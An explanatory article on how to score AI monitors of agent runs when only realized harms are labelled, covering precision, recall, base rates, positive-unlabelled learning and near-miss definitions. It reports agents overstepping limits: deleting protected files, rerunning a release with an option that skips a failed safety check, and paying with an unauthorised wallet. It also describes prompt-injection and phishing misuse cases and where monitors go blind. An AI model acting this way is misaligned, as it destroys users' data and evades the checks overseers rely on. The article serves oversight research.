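# Scoring AI monitors when only realized harms have ground truth

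## What AI monitors do and how they are scored

An AI monitor reads the record of an AI agent's actions, or of a conversation with an AI model, and scores how dangerous it looks. An agent here is a language model running in a loop. At each step it reads everything so far, then writes text or calls a tool, such as a shell command or an email program, whose output joins the record. The full record of one run, with its instructions, visible reasoning, actions and results, is called a trajectory. When the monitor's score passes a threshold, it raises an alarm, which may block the agent's action or only send the run to someone for review. Agents now take far more actions than people can watch, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally.

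To score a monitor, evaluators compare its alarms with the truth about each run. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to free up disk space but to leave one directory alone, because it holds the raw data of a finished experiment. The agent clears some caches, finds the disk still nearly full, and deletes the directory. A monitor rates the command 9 out of 10 for suspicion and raises an alarm. The next morning, the researcher finds that a nightly backup holds every file and restores them in ten minutes. The only ground truth in the team's log is whether anyone confirmed harm. Nobody did, so the team records the alarm as false.

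Some real deletions by AI agents have been reversed, and others have caused lasting damage. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked the AI model Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. The files were later restored from Dropbox. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a testing environment and mistook pointers to other folders for the folders themselves. It deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes and damaged the project's version history beyond recovery. Both agents deleted files that nobody had asked them to touch, and the outcomes differed largely because of where the owners kept copies. If only lasting damage counted, a monitor that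 raised an alarm on both would get one hit and one false alarm.

### What a monitor reads and what it puts out

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define a monitor by three choices: which part of the trajectory it sees, at which messages it gives a score, and how it computes that score from what it sees. In their experiments, scores run from 1 to 10, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first message whose score reaches a threshold.

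Developers disagree about how much a monitor should see. *How we monitor internal coding agents* reports that the monitor OpenAI ran on its own coding agents in March 2026 saw the full context, the tool calls and the agent's written reasoning. The monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The engineers removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not talk the monitor into a bad decision, and they removed tool outputs because they can contain hostile text. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the monitor worse on their test set, while showing it only tool calls led it to block things the user had plainly asked for. A drawback of the design is that if an agent cancels a job the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked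 the job up or made it up.

A monitor's performance also depends on what it is asked to rate. Pramod and colleagues tested one model on prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email or web page that the agent follows as though the user had written them. They measured AUC, the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful run above a random benign one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The model's AUC was 0.52 when they asked it to rate the intent of the tasks in the conversation, and 0.985 when they gave it the same conversation but asked it to rate the agent's current action.

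Large deployments combine several monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal states), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, a human response.

### Blocking an action and reviewing it later

Claude Code's monitor checks actions before they run. By default, the program used to ask the user's permission for each command or file change, and users said yes 93 percent of the time, often without much attention. In auto mode, which has been the default on several subscription plans since August 2026, a classifier decides instead (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The classifier does not check edits inside the project folder or tools that only read files. If it refuses an action, the agent receives the reason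 and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops and asks the user.

OpenAI's internal monitor works after the fact and sends more serious cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. That is soon enough to stop an agent from doing more damage, but too late to keep it from deleting a directory. The service that OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documents for outside developers also reviews reasoning and actions while the agent carries on working, but for some types of request it can stop the conversation when it finds a possible problem. OpenAI warns developers that an action may already be complete by then, and that stopping the conversation does not undo it.

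A run that is reviewed later has usually played out, so scorers can see how it ended, but they can't see what a blocked action would have led to.

### Control monitors and misuse monitors

A control monitor watches for an AI system acting against the wishes of those it works for. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. According to *Misalignment classifiers*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a control monitor is meant to reduce the risk that the agent poses, for instance by replacing or auditing dangerous tool calls. The post leaves the question of whether the agent knew it was breaking its rules to a different kind of classifier. The deleted directory is therefore a matter for a control monitor even if the agent misjudged what it could delete.

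A misuse monitor watches for people using an AI system to do harm. In one run from the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a user splits a theft into requests that each look innocent, and the agent complies throughout. It drafts an email that tricks people into giving up their passwords at message 14, and at message 25 commits to sending it. It then collects the passwords, logs in, and at message 68 sends the stolen data to the attacker.

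Prompt injection fits both descriptions, because an outsider exploits the agent and the agent fails its user. Pramod and colleagues classify it as misuse, but argue that a monitor should judge the agent's actions regardless of where the danger started.

### The four counts and the rates built on them

Once every run has a true label, each falls into one of four cells. The invented numbers below describe a monitor that reads 10,000 runs, 200 of them dangerous.

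| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous run | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives | 200 |
| Run without danger | 490 false positives | 9,310 true negatives | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous runs that raise an alarm, here 180 of 200, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of safe runs that raise an alarm, here 490 of 9,800, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 180 of 670, or about 27 percent. The last two are easy to confuse. Although this monitor flags only 5 percent of safe runs, nearly three quarters of its alarms are false.

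All of these numbers depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more dangerous runs but raises more false alarms. The choice of threshold usually depends on the review budget, meaning how many alarms people have time to read. At ten minutes each, 670 alarms take about 112 hours. A team with 40 hours can read 240, so it has to raise the threshold until only 240 come in, and it will probably lose some of the 180 true alarms. Pramod and colleagues express the budget as a 10 percent cap on the false positive rate and compare monitors by their recall under that cap.

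Anthropic's classifier shows the trade-off between false positives and misses. Its first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter told to err on the side of blocking, and its second stage reasons at length about whatever the filter catches. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, adding the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. On 52 real cases of an agent overstepping what its user had authorised, it raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine cases, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere between roughly 9 and 30 percent.

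Recall also ignores timing. It counts an alarm anywhere in the run, even at message 1 of the phishing case, before anything had happened, or at message 71, after the data had gone. Pramod and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure, which counts an alarm only if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. On split-up requests, a monitor that read the whole conversation and rated its intent had a recall of 96 percent, but its first alarm fell inside this window in 17 percent of harmful runs, even at the most favourable threshold within the budget. The best monitor they tested on that model reached 50 percent, and almost all of the loss came from alarms that were too early.

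### Why rare events make precision low

Precision depends on the traffic as much as on the monitor. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for the share of runs that are dangerous. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The first term in the denominator shrinks as dangerous runs become rarer, while the second hardly changes because nearly all the traffic is already safe. With *r* fixed at 90 percent and *f* at 5 percent, the monitor from the table has a precision of 95 percent on a test set where half the runs are dangerous, 27 percent where 2 percent are, and under 2 percent where one in a thousand is.

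Rates this low are realistic. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of bad behaviour: overselling success, and weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. In a public dataset, severe cases of each appeared in just under 2 percent of sessions. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the figures were 0.1 percent and zero respectively. Not all of these cases would count as dangerous in the sense used here, but the figures give a rough idea of the scale.

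When dangerous tool calls are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is very low. Anthropic's full pipeline has 83 percent recall and a 0.4 percent false positive rate. If one tool call in a thousand were dangerous, about one in six of its alarms would be correct, compared with about one in ninety for the filter alone. These are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because the one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption and the two error rates come from different test sets.

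Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in deployment, and two monitors' precision can be compared only on the same traffic. Pramod and colleagues leave out the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, for this reason. Low precision can be acceptable when false alarms cause little disruption. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually means the agent has to retry once. When a person has to deal with every alarm, the same precision may take up too much of their time.

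### Where the true label comes from

This arithmetic requires knowing which row of the table each run belongs in. That information can come from four sources, and the row for the deleted directory depends on which source is used.

Observed harm is the simplest ground truth. Someone reports damage and someone else confirms it, as with the 48,000 files. Such harm is hard to dispute. The alarm on the directory counts as a false alarm under this standard.

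A script can label a run without waiting for a complaint by comparing the files, accounts or database after the run with what should be there. In this case, the label depends on when the script runs, because the directory is missing only until the researcher restores the backup.

A reviewer can read the trajectory and judge it. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The reviewer can also be a model. Zhang gave a model a written rubric, and it marked whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was a tough call, and whether the case was severe. Most reviewers would presumably agree with the monitor's verdict on the directory, since the agent broke an explicit instruction. But a rubric can still make the judgement depend on the outcome. Zhang's rubric can count a case as severe if a destructive action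 is difficult to reverse, and a backup makes deletion easy to reverse. Reviewers also disagree with each other. When Pramod and colleagues had two models mark the message at which an agent first committed to harm, the models chose the same message in 67.5 percent of 40 runs.

Finally, a tester can plant a dangerous case and so know its label in advance. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send confidential data to outsiders, and its pipeline missed 5.7 percent of them, a third of its miss rate on the real cases. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the invented cases were easier.

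Each of these sources still needs a definition of harm. Pramod and colleagues built runs in which a user asks for something harmful and the agent refuses before doing any of it. They define harm by the agent's actions, so they count an alarm on such a run as a false positive, although a company looking for malicious users might want that alarm. With most models, their action-rating monitors raised alarms on 28 to 48 percent of these runs.

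### What OpenAI means by a flag

OpenAI tells developers in its documentation that a flag from its monitor means the agent's actions need review. A flag does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against its instructions, and the monitor can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems. Developers who receive an alert should treat its category as a concern to investigate. The alert may not include a reason, and any reason it does include describes the category rather than what happened.

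OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* also says that a pause does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. OpenAI asks users to compare the findings with what they wanted the agent to do. Where the product allows it, users can let the run continue if they believe the actions were safe and followed their instructions. Their decision is a kind of label, but it may be biased toward continuing because they want the task finished.

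The alarm on the deleted directory was correct by OpenAI's definition, because the agent had been told to keep the directory and someone needed to review the deletion. The monitor did not need information about the backup to flag it correctly.

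## How counting only realized harm distorts a monitor's score

The alarm on the deleted directory was logged as false because a backup existed. One alarm logged this way barely changes a monitor's score. But if most dangerous runs end harmlessly, such alarms can make up a large share of a good monitor's total, and a team that scores monitors only by realized harm may choose the worse of two.

### Two monitors scored two ways

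Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs in a month, and 200 of these are dangerous. A run is dangerous if at some point the chance of harm, given what anyone could have known then, exceeded a limit the company had set. Twenty of the 200 end in confirmed harm. The other 180 are near misses, meaning they end without harm. Two monitors read every run after it finishes. Monitor A looks for dangerous actions, while Monitor B looks for visible damage, such as an error about missing files or a user asking where the data went.

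| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on harmful runs (of 20) | 16 | 18 |
| Alarms on near misses (of 180) | 144 | 2 |
| Alarms on safe runs (of 99,800) | 240 | 10 |
| Precision by outcome | 4% | 60% |
| Recall by outcome | 80% | 90% |
| Precision by danger | 40% | 67% |
| Recall by danger | 80% | 10% |

The two rows marked "by outcome" use an outcome label, which records only whether harm occurred. The last two rows use a danger label, which records whether the run was dangerous, however it ended.

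When only realized harm counts, B scores better on both measures. A has 384 false positives, but 144 of them are near misses. When every dangerous run counts, B still has higher precision because it raises so few alarms, but it misses 180 of the 200 dangerous runs. A company that chose B would mostly get alerts about damage its users could already see.

### What happens to precision and recall

Monitor A's numbers follow a general rule. Let *h* be the chance that a dangerous run ends in harm, here 20 in 200, or 10 percent. The rule holds if harm occurs only in dangerous runs, the alarm does not change how a run ends, and the monitor is equally likely to flag a dangerous run whether or not it ends in harm.

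Precision by outcome is the chance that a flagged run ended in harm. For that to happen the run must have been dangerous, and the danger must have led to harm:

P(harm | alarm) = P(danger | alarm) × P(harm | danger, alarm).

Independence makes the last factor equal to *h*, which gives

outcome precision = *h* × danger precision.

Recall works differently because it starts from the harmful runs. If alarm and harm are independent, the harmful runs are a random draw from the dangerous ones as far as the monitor is concerned:

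P(alarm | harm) = P(alarm | danger).

Expected recall is therefore the same under both labels. For A, precision falls from 40 percent to 4 percent and recall stays at 80 percent.

Counting only realized harm limits the outcome precision that even a perfect monitor can reach. A monitor that flagged the 200 dangerous runs and nothing else would have an outcome precision of 10 percent, and nine in ten of its alarms would be counted as false. Outcome precision also depends on factors unrelated to the monitor. If the company installs better backups and *h* drops from 10 percent to 2 percent, A's outcome precision drops from 4 percent to 0.8 percent, although neither the monitor nor the agents have changed.

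Agents can attempt harmful actions much more often than they complete them. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave Llama 3.1 access to a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. On tasks that required some arithmetic first, the model attempted a forbidden transfer in 82 percent of runs when the software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41 percent of runs when the software allowed them. These figures come from separate runs of an old model, so their ratio does not estimate *h* for current agents.

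If two monitors both satisfy the independence assumption and run on the same traffic, the same *h* multiplies the precision of each. Outcome labels then make both monitors look less precise than they are, but still rank them correctly on average.

### How Monitor B breaks the rule

B flags 90 percent of harmful runs and about 1 percent of near misses, so its alarms are anything but independent of harm. Its recall by danger is a weighted average of the two:

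danger recall = *h* × (recall on harmful runs) + (1 − *h*) × (recall on near misses).

With B's numbers, this is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1.1%, or 10 percent. Outcome recall is 90 percent because it leaves out the near misses, which make up nine tenths of the dangerous runs.

B's outcome precision is six times *h*, which is itself a warning sign, because any monitor whose alarms are independent of harm has an expected outcome precision of at most *h*. A company with even a rough idea of *h* could tell that something about the harmful endings was triggering B's alarms.

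What real monitors read may introduce some of this dependence. Claude Code's monitor judges an action before it runs, so it cannot respond to damage the action hasn't caused yet. OpenAI's internal monitor reads the whole record afterwards, which may well help it recognise danger. On data with outcome labels, though, part of its score could come from reading how the run ended. One way to check would be to cut each record off just after the dangerous action and score the monitor again.

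Dependence between detection and harm can reflect good monitoring. Suppose that half of the 200 dangerous runs each had an 18 percent chance of ending in harm and the other half a 2 percent chance, which still gives 20 expected harms. A monitor that catches 90 of the riskier runs and 30 of the less risky ones has a danger recall of 60 percent but an expected outcome recall of 84 percent. The higher figure is fair because the monitor catches most of the runs that matter more. But a monitor that flags runs only after damage occurs could also have an outcome recall of 84 percent, so the figure alone does not show whether a monitor is good at spotting serious risks.

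### Too few harms to measure recall

Even when the independence assumption holds, outcome recall is estimated from very few runs. Monitor A caught 16 of 20 harmful runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for its true recall of about 58 to 92 percent. With danger labels, the company can count 200 runs, of which A caught 160, and the interval narrows to between 74 and 85 percent.

B's two extra catches are very weak evidence of which monitor is better at finding harmful runs. In the pattern most favourable to B, it caught everything A caught plus two more. If the monitors were equally good, two runs that only one of them caught would both go to the same monitor half the time.

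These intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. The more familiar method, which takes the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails badly here. If a monitor caught all 20 harmful runs, the standard error would be zero and the interval would be a single point at 100 percent. Wilson's interval would run from 84 to 100 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason. In one of its simulations with 100 test questions, the familiar method's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time.

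When no harms occur, recall is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. A smaller company with 10,000 runs a month and the same rates would have about 20 dangerous runs, and in roughly one month in eight none of them would end in harm. In such a month, any monitor that raised an alarm would also have an outcome precision of zero, however good it was.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows how rare alerts for the most serious events can be. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor processed tens of millions of runs over five months, and no real conversation triggered its highest severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. The alert counts alone don't show whether no top-severity event occurred or the monitor missed one.

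### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Machine learning researchers have studied labels of this kind for about two decades. In learning from positive and unlabelled data, the only labelled examples are some of the positives, so an unlabelled example may be positive or negative (Bekker and Davis, 2018, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*). Medical records, for example, list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it.

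For an AI monitor, the positives are the dangerous runs. Only the few that led to confirmed harm are labelled, while the near misses are mixed in with the safe runs, unlabelled. Scoring by outcome treats every unlabelled run as negative. Bekker and Davis call this the "most naive" assumption in the field, but note that people often make it because it lets them use standard methods.

The central result comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, so that each has the same chance *c* of receiving a label. Write *x* for everything the classifier can see about an example. Then

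P(label | *x*) = *c* × P(positive | *x*).

The proof takes one step. An example gets a label only if it is positive and someone then labels it, and a positive example is labelled with probability *c* whatever *x* is. When the positives are dangerous runs and the label is confirmed harm, *c* is *h*, and the result is the single-run version of the rule for precision. In a small demonstration, Elkan and Noto generated 500 positive and 1,000 negative points and labelled a fifth of the positives. Using 20 held-out labelled points, they estimated *c* at 0.193, close to the true 0.2.

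Bekker and Davis explain that, under the random-sample assumption, recall can be estimated from the labelled positives alone, but precision cannot. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) show in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that estimating precision reduces to estimating how many positives are hidden among the unlabelled examples. For Monitor A, the company estimates precision by dividing 4 percent by *h*. It gets 40 percent if it correctly puts *h* at 10 percent, but 80 percent if it guesses 5 percent and 20 percent if it guesses 20 percent.

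Outcome labels alone do not determine *h*, because 20 harms could come from 200 dangerous runs with a 10 percent chance each or from 40 with a 50 percent chance. Estimating *h* also requires reading runs that ended harmlessly. Randomly sampling all traffic would be slow, since 1,000 runs would contain about two near misses. Reading 100 of A's 400 alarms is much more efficient and should find about 40 dangerous runs. That would put A's danger precision between about 31 and 50 percent without knowing *h*, but it would not reveal the dangerous runs that A missed.

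### When the labelled runs are not a random sample

The dangerous runs that get labeled because they caused harm are rarely a random sample of all dangerous runs. Bekker and Davis give the example of a patient whose decision to see a doctor depends on how severe the symptoms are, and they describe a common pattern in which the positives that most resemble negatives are the least likely to be labeled. With AI agents, someone is bound to notice a deleted directory eventually, but a copy of a confidential file sent to the wrong address may go unnoticed.

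Monitor B shows how badly the random-sample assumption can mislead. Its outcome recall is 90 percent, and it raises 30 alarms. If it caught 90 percent of all dangerous runs, the month's traffic could contain at most 33 of them, but it contains 200.

The same caution applies to some evidence that looks favourable. SecurityBrief New Zealand also reports OpenAI's statement that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported. That is 100 percent recall, but only on the cases employees noticed and chose to report, which may be easier to spot than the rest.

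Researchers can correct for biased labels if they know how likely each positive example was to be labelled. They weight each labelled example by one divided by that chance, so if a type of danger leads to confirmed harm one time in a hundred, each labelled example of it gets a weight of 100. In practice these chances are usually unknown, as *PUe* (2026) points out, and have to be estimated. The correction can go badly wrong when an estimate is too close to zero. The method cannot correct for a type of danger that never leads to confirmed harm, because there are no labelled examples to weight.

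A monitor can also introduce the bias itself. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for false alarms among unreviewed alarms, treating safe runs as the positives. Their known positives were safe runs that the monitor had not flagged, but the safe runs they were looking for had all been flagged, so the known examples were necessarily unrepresentative. Their method adjusts for this, and it found a third more false alarms than the best existing method when reviewers could read only 5 percent of the unreviewed alarms.

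### Tuning a monitor on outcome labels

A distorted score does more damage once a team uses it to adjust the monitor. Suppose the company trains a classifier to predict the outcome label and raises an alarm whenever the predicted probability exceeds 50 percent. Under the random-sample assumption, even a run that is certainly dangerous gets a prediction of only 10 percent, so a well-calibrated classifier never raises an alarm. To correct this, Elkan and Noto multiply the threshold by *c*, which here lowers it to 5 percent. The classifier's ranking of the runs needs no correction.

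Many monitors are language models following a written prompt, and teams run into a similar problem when they set these monitors' thresholds by looking at past alarms. If the company requires at least half of A's alarms to be followed by actual harm, no threshold will reliably meet that requirement, because the expected share is at most 10 percent. Raising the threshold will only reduce the number of alarms.

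Changing the prompt is riskier, because it can turn A into something like B. When scored by outcome, B has a much higher F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) than A, 0.72 compared with 0.08. When scored by danger, A's F1 is higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.17. A team that tried many prompts and kept the one with the best outcome F1 would tend to end up with a monitor that waits for evidence of damage, even if nobody on the team wanted one.

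A team can tune on outcome labels more safely by fixing the share of known harmful runs it wants to catch and choosing the version that reaches that share with the fewest alarms. Bekker and Davis note that, for a fixed recall, the classifier with the fewest alarms also has the lowest false positive rate. This method requires no estimate of *h*, but it does require the harmful runs to be a fair sample of the dangerous ones, and a team using it would still pick B over A if B were among the candidates.

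### The case for outcome labels

Supporters of outcome labels can argue that a monitor's purpose is to reduce harm, so its score should count harm. They can add that harm can be checked, whereas danger is a matter of opinion, and that if alarms on harmless runs can count as correct, the monitor's builders can excuse any false alarm as a near miss.

Harm is what matters, but it doesn't follow that runs should be labeled by outcome. A company scores a monitor to decide whether to rely on it next month, and luck partly determined which of last month's dangerous runs ended in harm. If agents repeat the 180 near misses and *h* stays at 10 percent, about 18 of the repeats will end in harm. Monitor A would flag most of these runs for their dangerous actions, while monitor B would flag them once the damage was visible, which is too late to prevent it but may help with repairs.

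Outcomes are still evidence about danger. *Judgment by Outcomes* (Lipshitz, 1995) reports an objection by the psychologists Hershey and Baron, who argued that research had failed to show that judging decisions by their outcomes is a bias. Their objection has some force here, but only for runs that end in harm. Suppose a reviewer thinks a run is equally likely to have been dangerous or safe. If it ended in harm, the reviewer can be nearly certain that it was dangerous, because safe runs almost never end that way. If it ended harmlessly, the probability of danger falls only from 50 to 47 percent, because nine in ten dangerous runs also end harmlessly.

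Concern for harm also doesn't justify rejecting A just because only 4 percent of its alarms come from harmful runs. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewers spend a little over four hours for each harmful run they find. Whether that is too much time depends on how severe the harm is and whether the alarm comes early enough to limit it.

Harm can be checked only partly. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared two AI judges on agent runs in three test environments. One judge read the trajectory, while the other could inspect only the files, accounts and settings that the agent left behind. On 127 runs in which harm had occurred, the first judge found 60 percent of the harms and the second found 78 percent. Together they found 86 percent and missed 18 harms. In one case an agent had deleted documents, and the second judge couldn't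 tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

If a company took its harm labels from a judge that reads trajectories, it would miss two in five harms. A monitor that reads the same trajectories would probably miss many of the same harms, and those misses wouldn't count against its recall. However, the judge that inspects the final state raised more false alarms than the trajectory judge (14 versus 6) on the 86 harmless runs in the one environment with human labels.

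Harm can also take months to discover. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents involving its agents, most of them from May or June. In one, a model paid for something on June 26 with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, and OpenAI found out in September. If a monitor had flagged that run in June, a team scoring the monitor in July by known harm would have counted the flag as a false alarm.

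This premise is right only in that confirmed harm is hard to dispute. The four harmful runs that A missed are misses under either label, and the company should read them first. A run with no confirmed harm can't be labeled safe with the same confidence. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) handles doubtful cases sensibly. It counts only violations that an agent carried out, but when it finds no violation in a run and some judgement remains unresolved, it excludes the run from the calculation rather than recording it as safe.

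The worry about excuses is the most serious of the three. If A's developers could persuade the company that half of the 240 alarms on safe runs were near misses, A's danger precision would rise from 40 to 70 percent. Its recall would rise from 80 to nearly 88 percent, because A had caught all the runs newly counted as dangerous. Outcome labels leave developers much less room to argue that false alarms were correct.

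But the company can write down what counts as dangerous before any alarms are raised, have people other than the developers apply that definition without knowing which runs raised an alarm, and include runs on which the monitor stayed silent. A broad definition then adds misses as well as catches. The definition can also exclude luck explicitly. The judge for *HINTBench* (2026), a test set of agent trajectories, is told to evaluate what the agent did and claimed, "not what the environment returned".

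A monitor can do poorly under danger labels too. Yan and colleagues labelled runs as safe or unsafe and examined 510 alarms across four combinations of monitor and dataset. Between 39 and 58 percent of the alarms were on safe runs, though these shares depend on how common unsafe runs were in the test data.

Alarms that come to nothing can do harm that a danger label may hide. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that when the share of false tornado warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher. A plausible reason is that people stop taking shelter. A tornado warning counts as false when no tornado appears, so the false-alarm rate that was related to deaths is based on an outcome label. Unlike residents who see only a quiet sky, reviewers of AI alarms can read the run and find the deletion that a backup happened to undo.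 That may keep them attentive through a long series of near misses, but it will not help with the 240 alarms on runs where they find nothing wrong.

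## What counts as a near miss

The comparison of Monitors A and B started with 180 near misses already identified. In real traffic, someone has to decide which runs qualify. If the definition is too loose, a monitor's developers can pass off almost any false alarm as a near miss. If it is too strict, correct alarms count as errors again. Safety regulators and AI policy bodies have defined the term in several ways, and the directory restored from a backup counts as a near miss under only some of their definitions.

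### Definitions from workplaces and AI policy

*Incident Investigation*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), asks employers to investigate close calls, meaning events that injured nobody but could have done so "if the circumstances had been slightly different". A longer definition, often attributed to OSHA, covers events in which "a slight shift in time or position" would have injured someone or damaged property. A hammer that falls from a scaffold and lands a metre from a worker is a near miss under both definitions.

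This test measures how close the actual event came to a harmful one. Closeness is easy to see with a falling hammer, but with an AI agent it is harder to judge and can be misleading. For example, an agent told to delete a folder called results_old and keep one called results_new is always one word away from a serious loss, even if it copies the right name and checks it twice.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is trying to standardise how countries report AI incidents. Its *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* records a 2023 working definition of a near miss as an event in which an AI system almost caused harm, but circumstances rather than safety measures prevented it. The example is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a junction but causes no identified harm. The deleted directory would not qualify, because the backup that prevented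 harm is a safety measure. The OECD's experts later merged near misses into a broader category, hazards, because they found it difficult to determine objectively when an event had almost caused harm.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm means injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions. The OECD also applies them to the news, using language models to sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents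 and Hazards Monitor*).

The hazard category is too broad for labelling runs. It covers both a self-driving car on sale with known defects and the same car failing to stop at a junction. An agent with permission to delete files could plausibly cause harm in every one of a company's 100,000 monthly runs, but a monitor that flagged all of them would be useless.

The definitions the OECD collected from other fields vary just as much. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, allows any incident that did no harm to be called a near miss. EU aviation law has a stricter category, the "serious incident", for circumstances indicating that an accident was highly probable. The aviation definition is the best model for scoring monitors because it depends on how probable an accident was, regardless of what prevented it.

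Reporting systems don't have to cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists how far a risk has materialised as one of seven dimensions on which such systems differ. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included incidents that "might have led" to death or serious damage, and EU law on medical devices has similar wording. But *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the final Act requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. California's AI safety law, SB 53, also requires actual harm in most cases.

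### A definition in three parts

For scoring a monitor, a run counts as a near miss if a specified harm did not occur but its chance was above a set limit at some point in the run, judged on what could be known then. A reviewer must also be able to say what prevented the harm.

In the first condition, "what could be known then" means what someone could conclude from the full record up to that point and general knowledge of how such actions turn out. The reviewer treats facts the record had not yet established as uncertain, whether they later prove reassuring or alarming. If an agent deletes a database without checking whether anyone uses it, the reviewer has to ask how often such databases are in use.

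The reviewer uses the full record even if the monitor saw less. Claude Code's monitor, for example, doesn't see tool outputs. If one of those outputs had shown the agent that the database was in use, the run was dangerous, and a monitor that didn't flag it missed it. The score therefore includes misses caused by hiding tool outputs from the monitor.

The chance of harm also has to exclude the effect of safeguards that act after the agent does, including the monitor itself. Otherwise a monitor that blocked every dangerous action would make every run safe, and all of its alarms would count as false. Backups that the agent didn't make have to be excluded too, but a copy that it made before deleting anything counts in its favour, because making the copy was part of its conduct. *ATBench* (2026), a test set of agent trajectories, similarly includes high-stakes actions without safeguards such as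 verification or backups in one of its categories of unsafe behaviour.

The second condition must name a specific harm, because an event can cause one harm and narrowly avoid a worse one. Gomez and colleagues describe a platform for AI agents that exposed its database. They rated the realized harm at 2 to 3 on a scale where 5 is catastrophic, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. Whether an event is labeled a near miss can also depend on which harms are counted. Suppose an agent emails personal data to the wrong person, who deletes it unread. A company that counts only misuse of the data would call this a near miss. The same email could already be an incident under the OECD's definitions, which count a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights as a harm.

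The condition also needs a date, because "no harm" means that nobody had found any by the time of labelling. A company should expect to revise some of these labels.

The third condition makes it harder to excuse false alarms. To count an alarm as a near miss, a developer has to describe a specific path to harm and what interrupted it. For example, it is enough that a command deleted the only working copy of the raw data and that a nightly backup held another. Showing only that the command could have been dangerous does not meet the condition.

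### Why harm did not follow

Suppose again that the agent tries to delete the protected directory. It might mistype the path and, by luck, delete nothing. It might move the files to a trash folder, then correct itself and move them back. Another safeguard might prevent the loss, such as an operating system that refuses the command or a backup that restores the files. Or the monitor might block the command. All of these runs can be near misses, but what we can conclude about the next run depends on why there was no lasting harm.

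If a deletion failed only because the agent mistyped the path, that gives no protection next time. A backup protects against later deletions only if it covers those files too. If the agent noticed its own mistake, that is some evidence that it will notice similar ones. If the monitor blocked the command, the block may be why no harm occurred, and a team that logged the alarm as false would be penalising the monitor for preventing damage.

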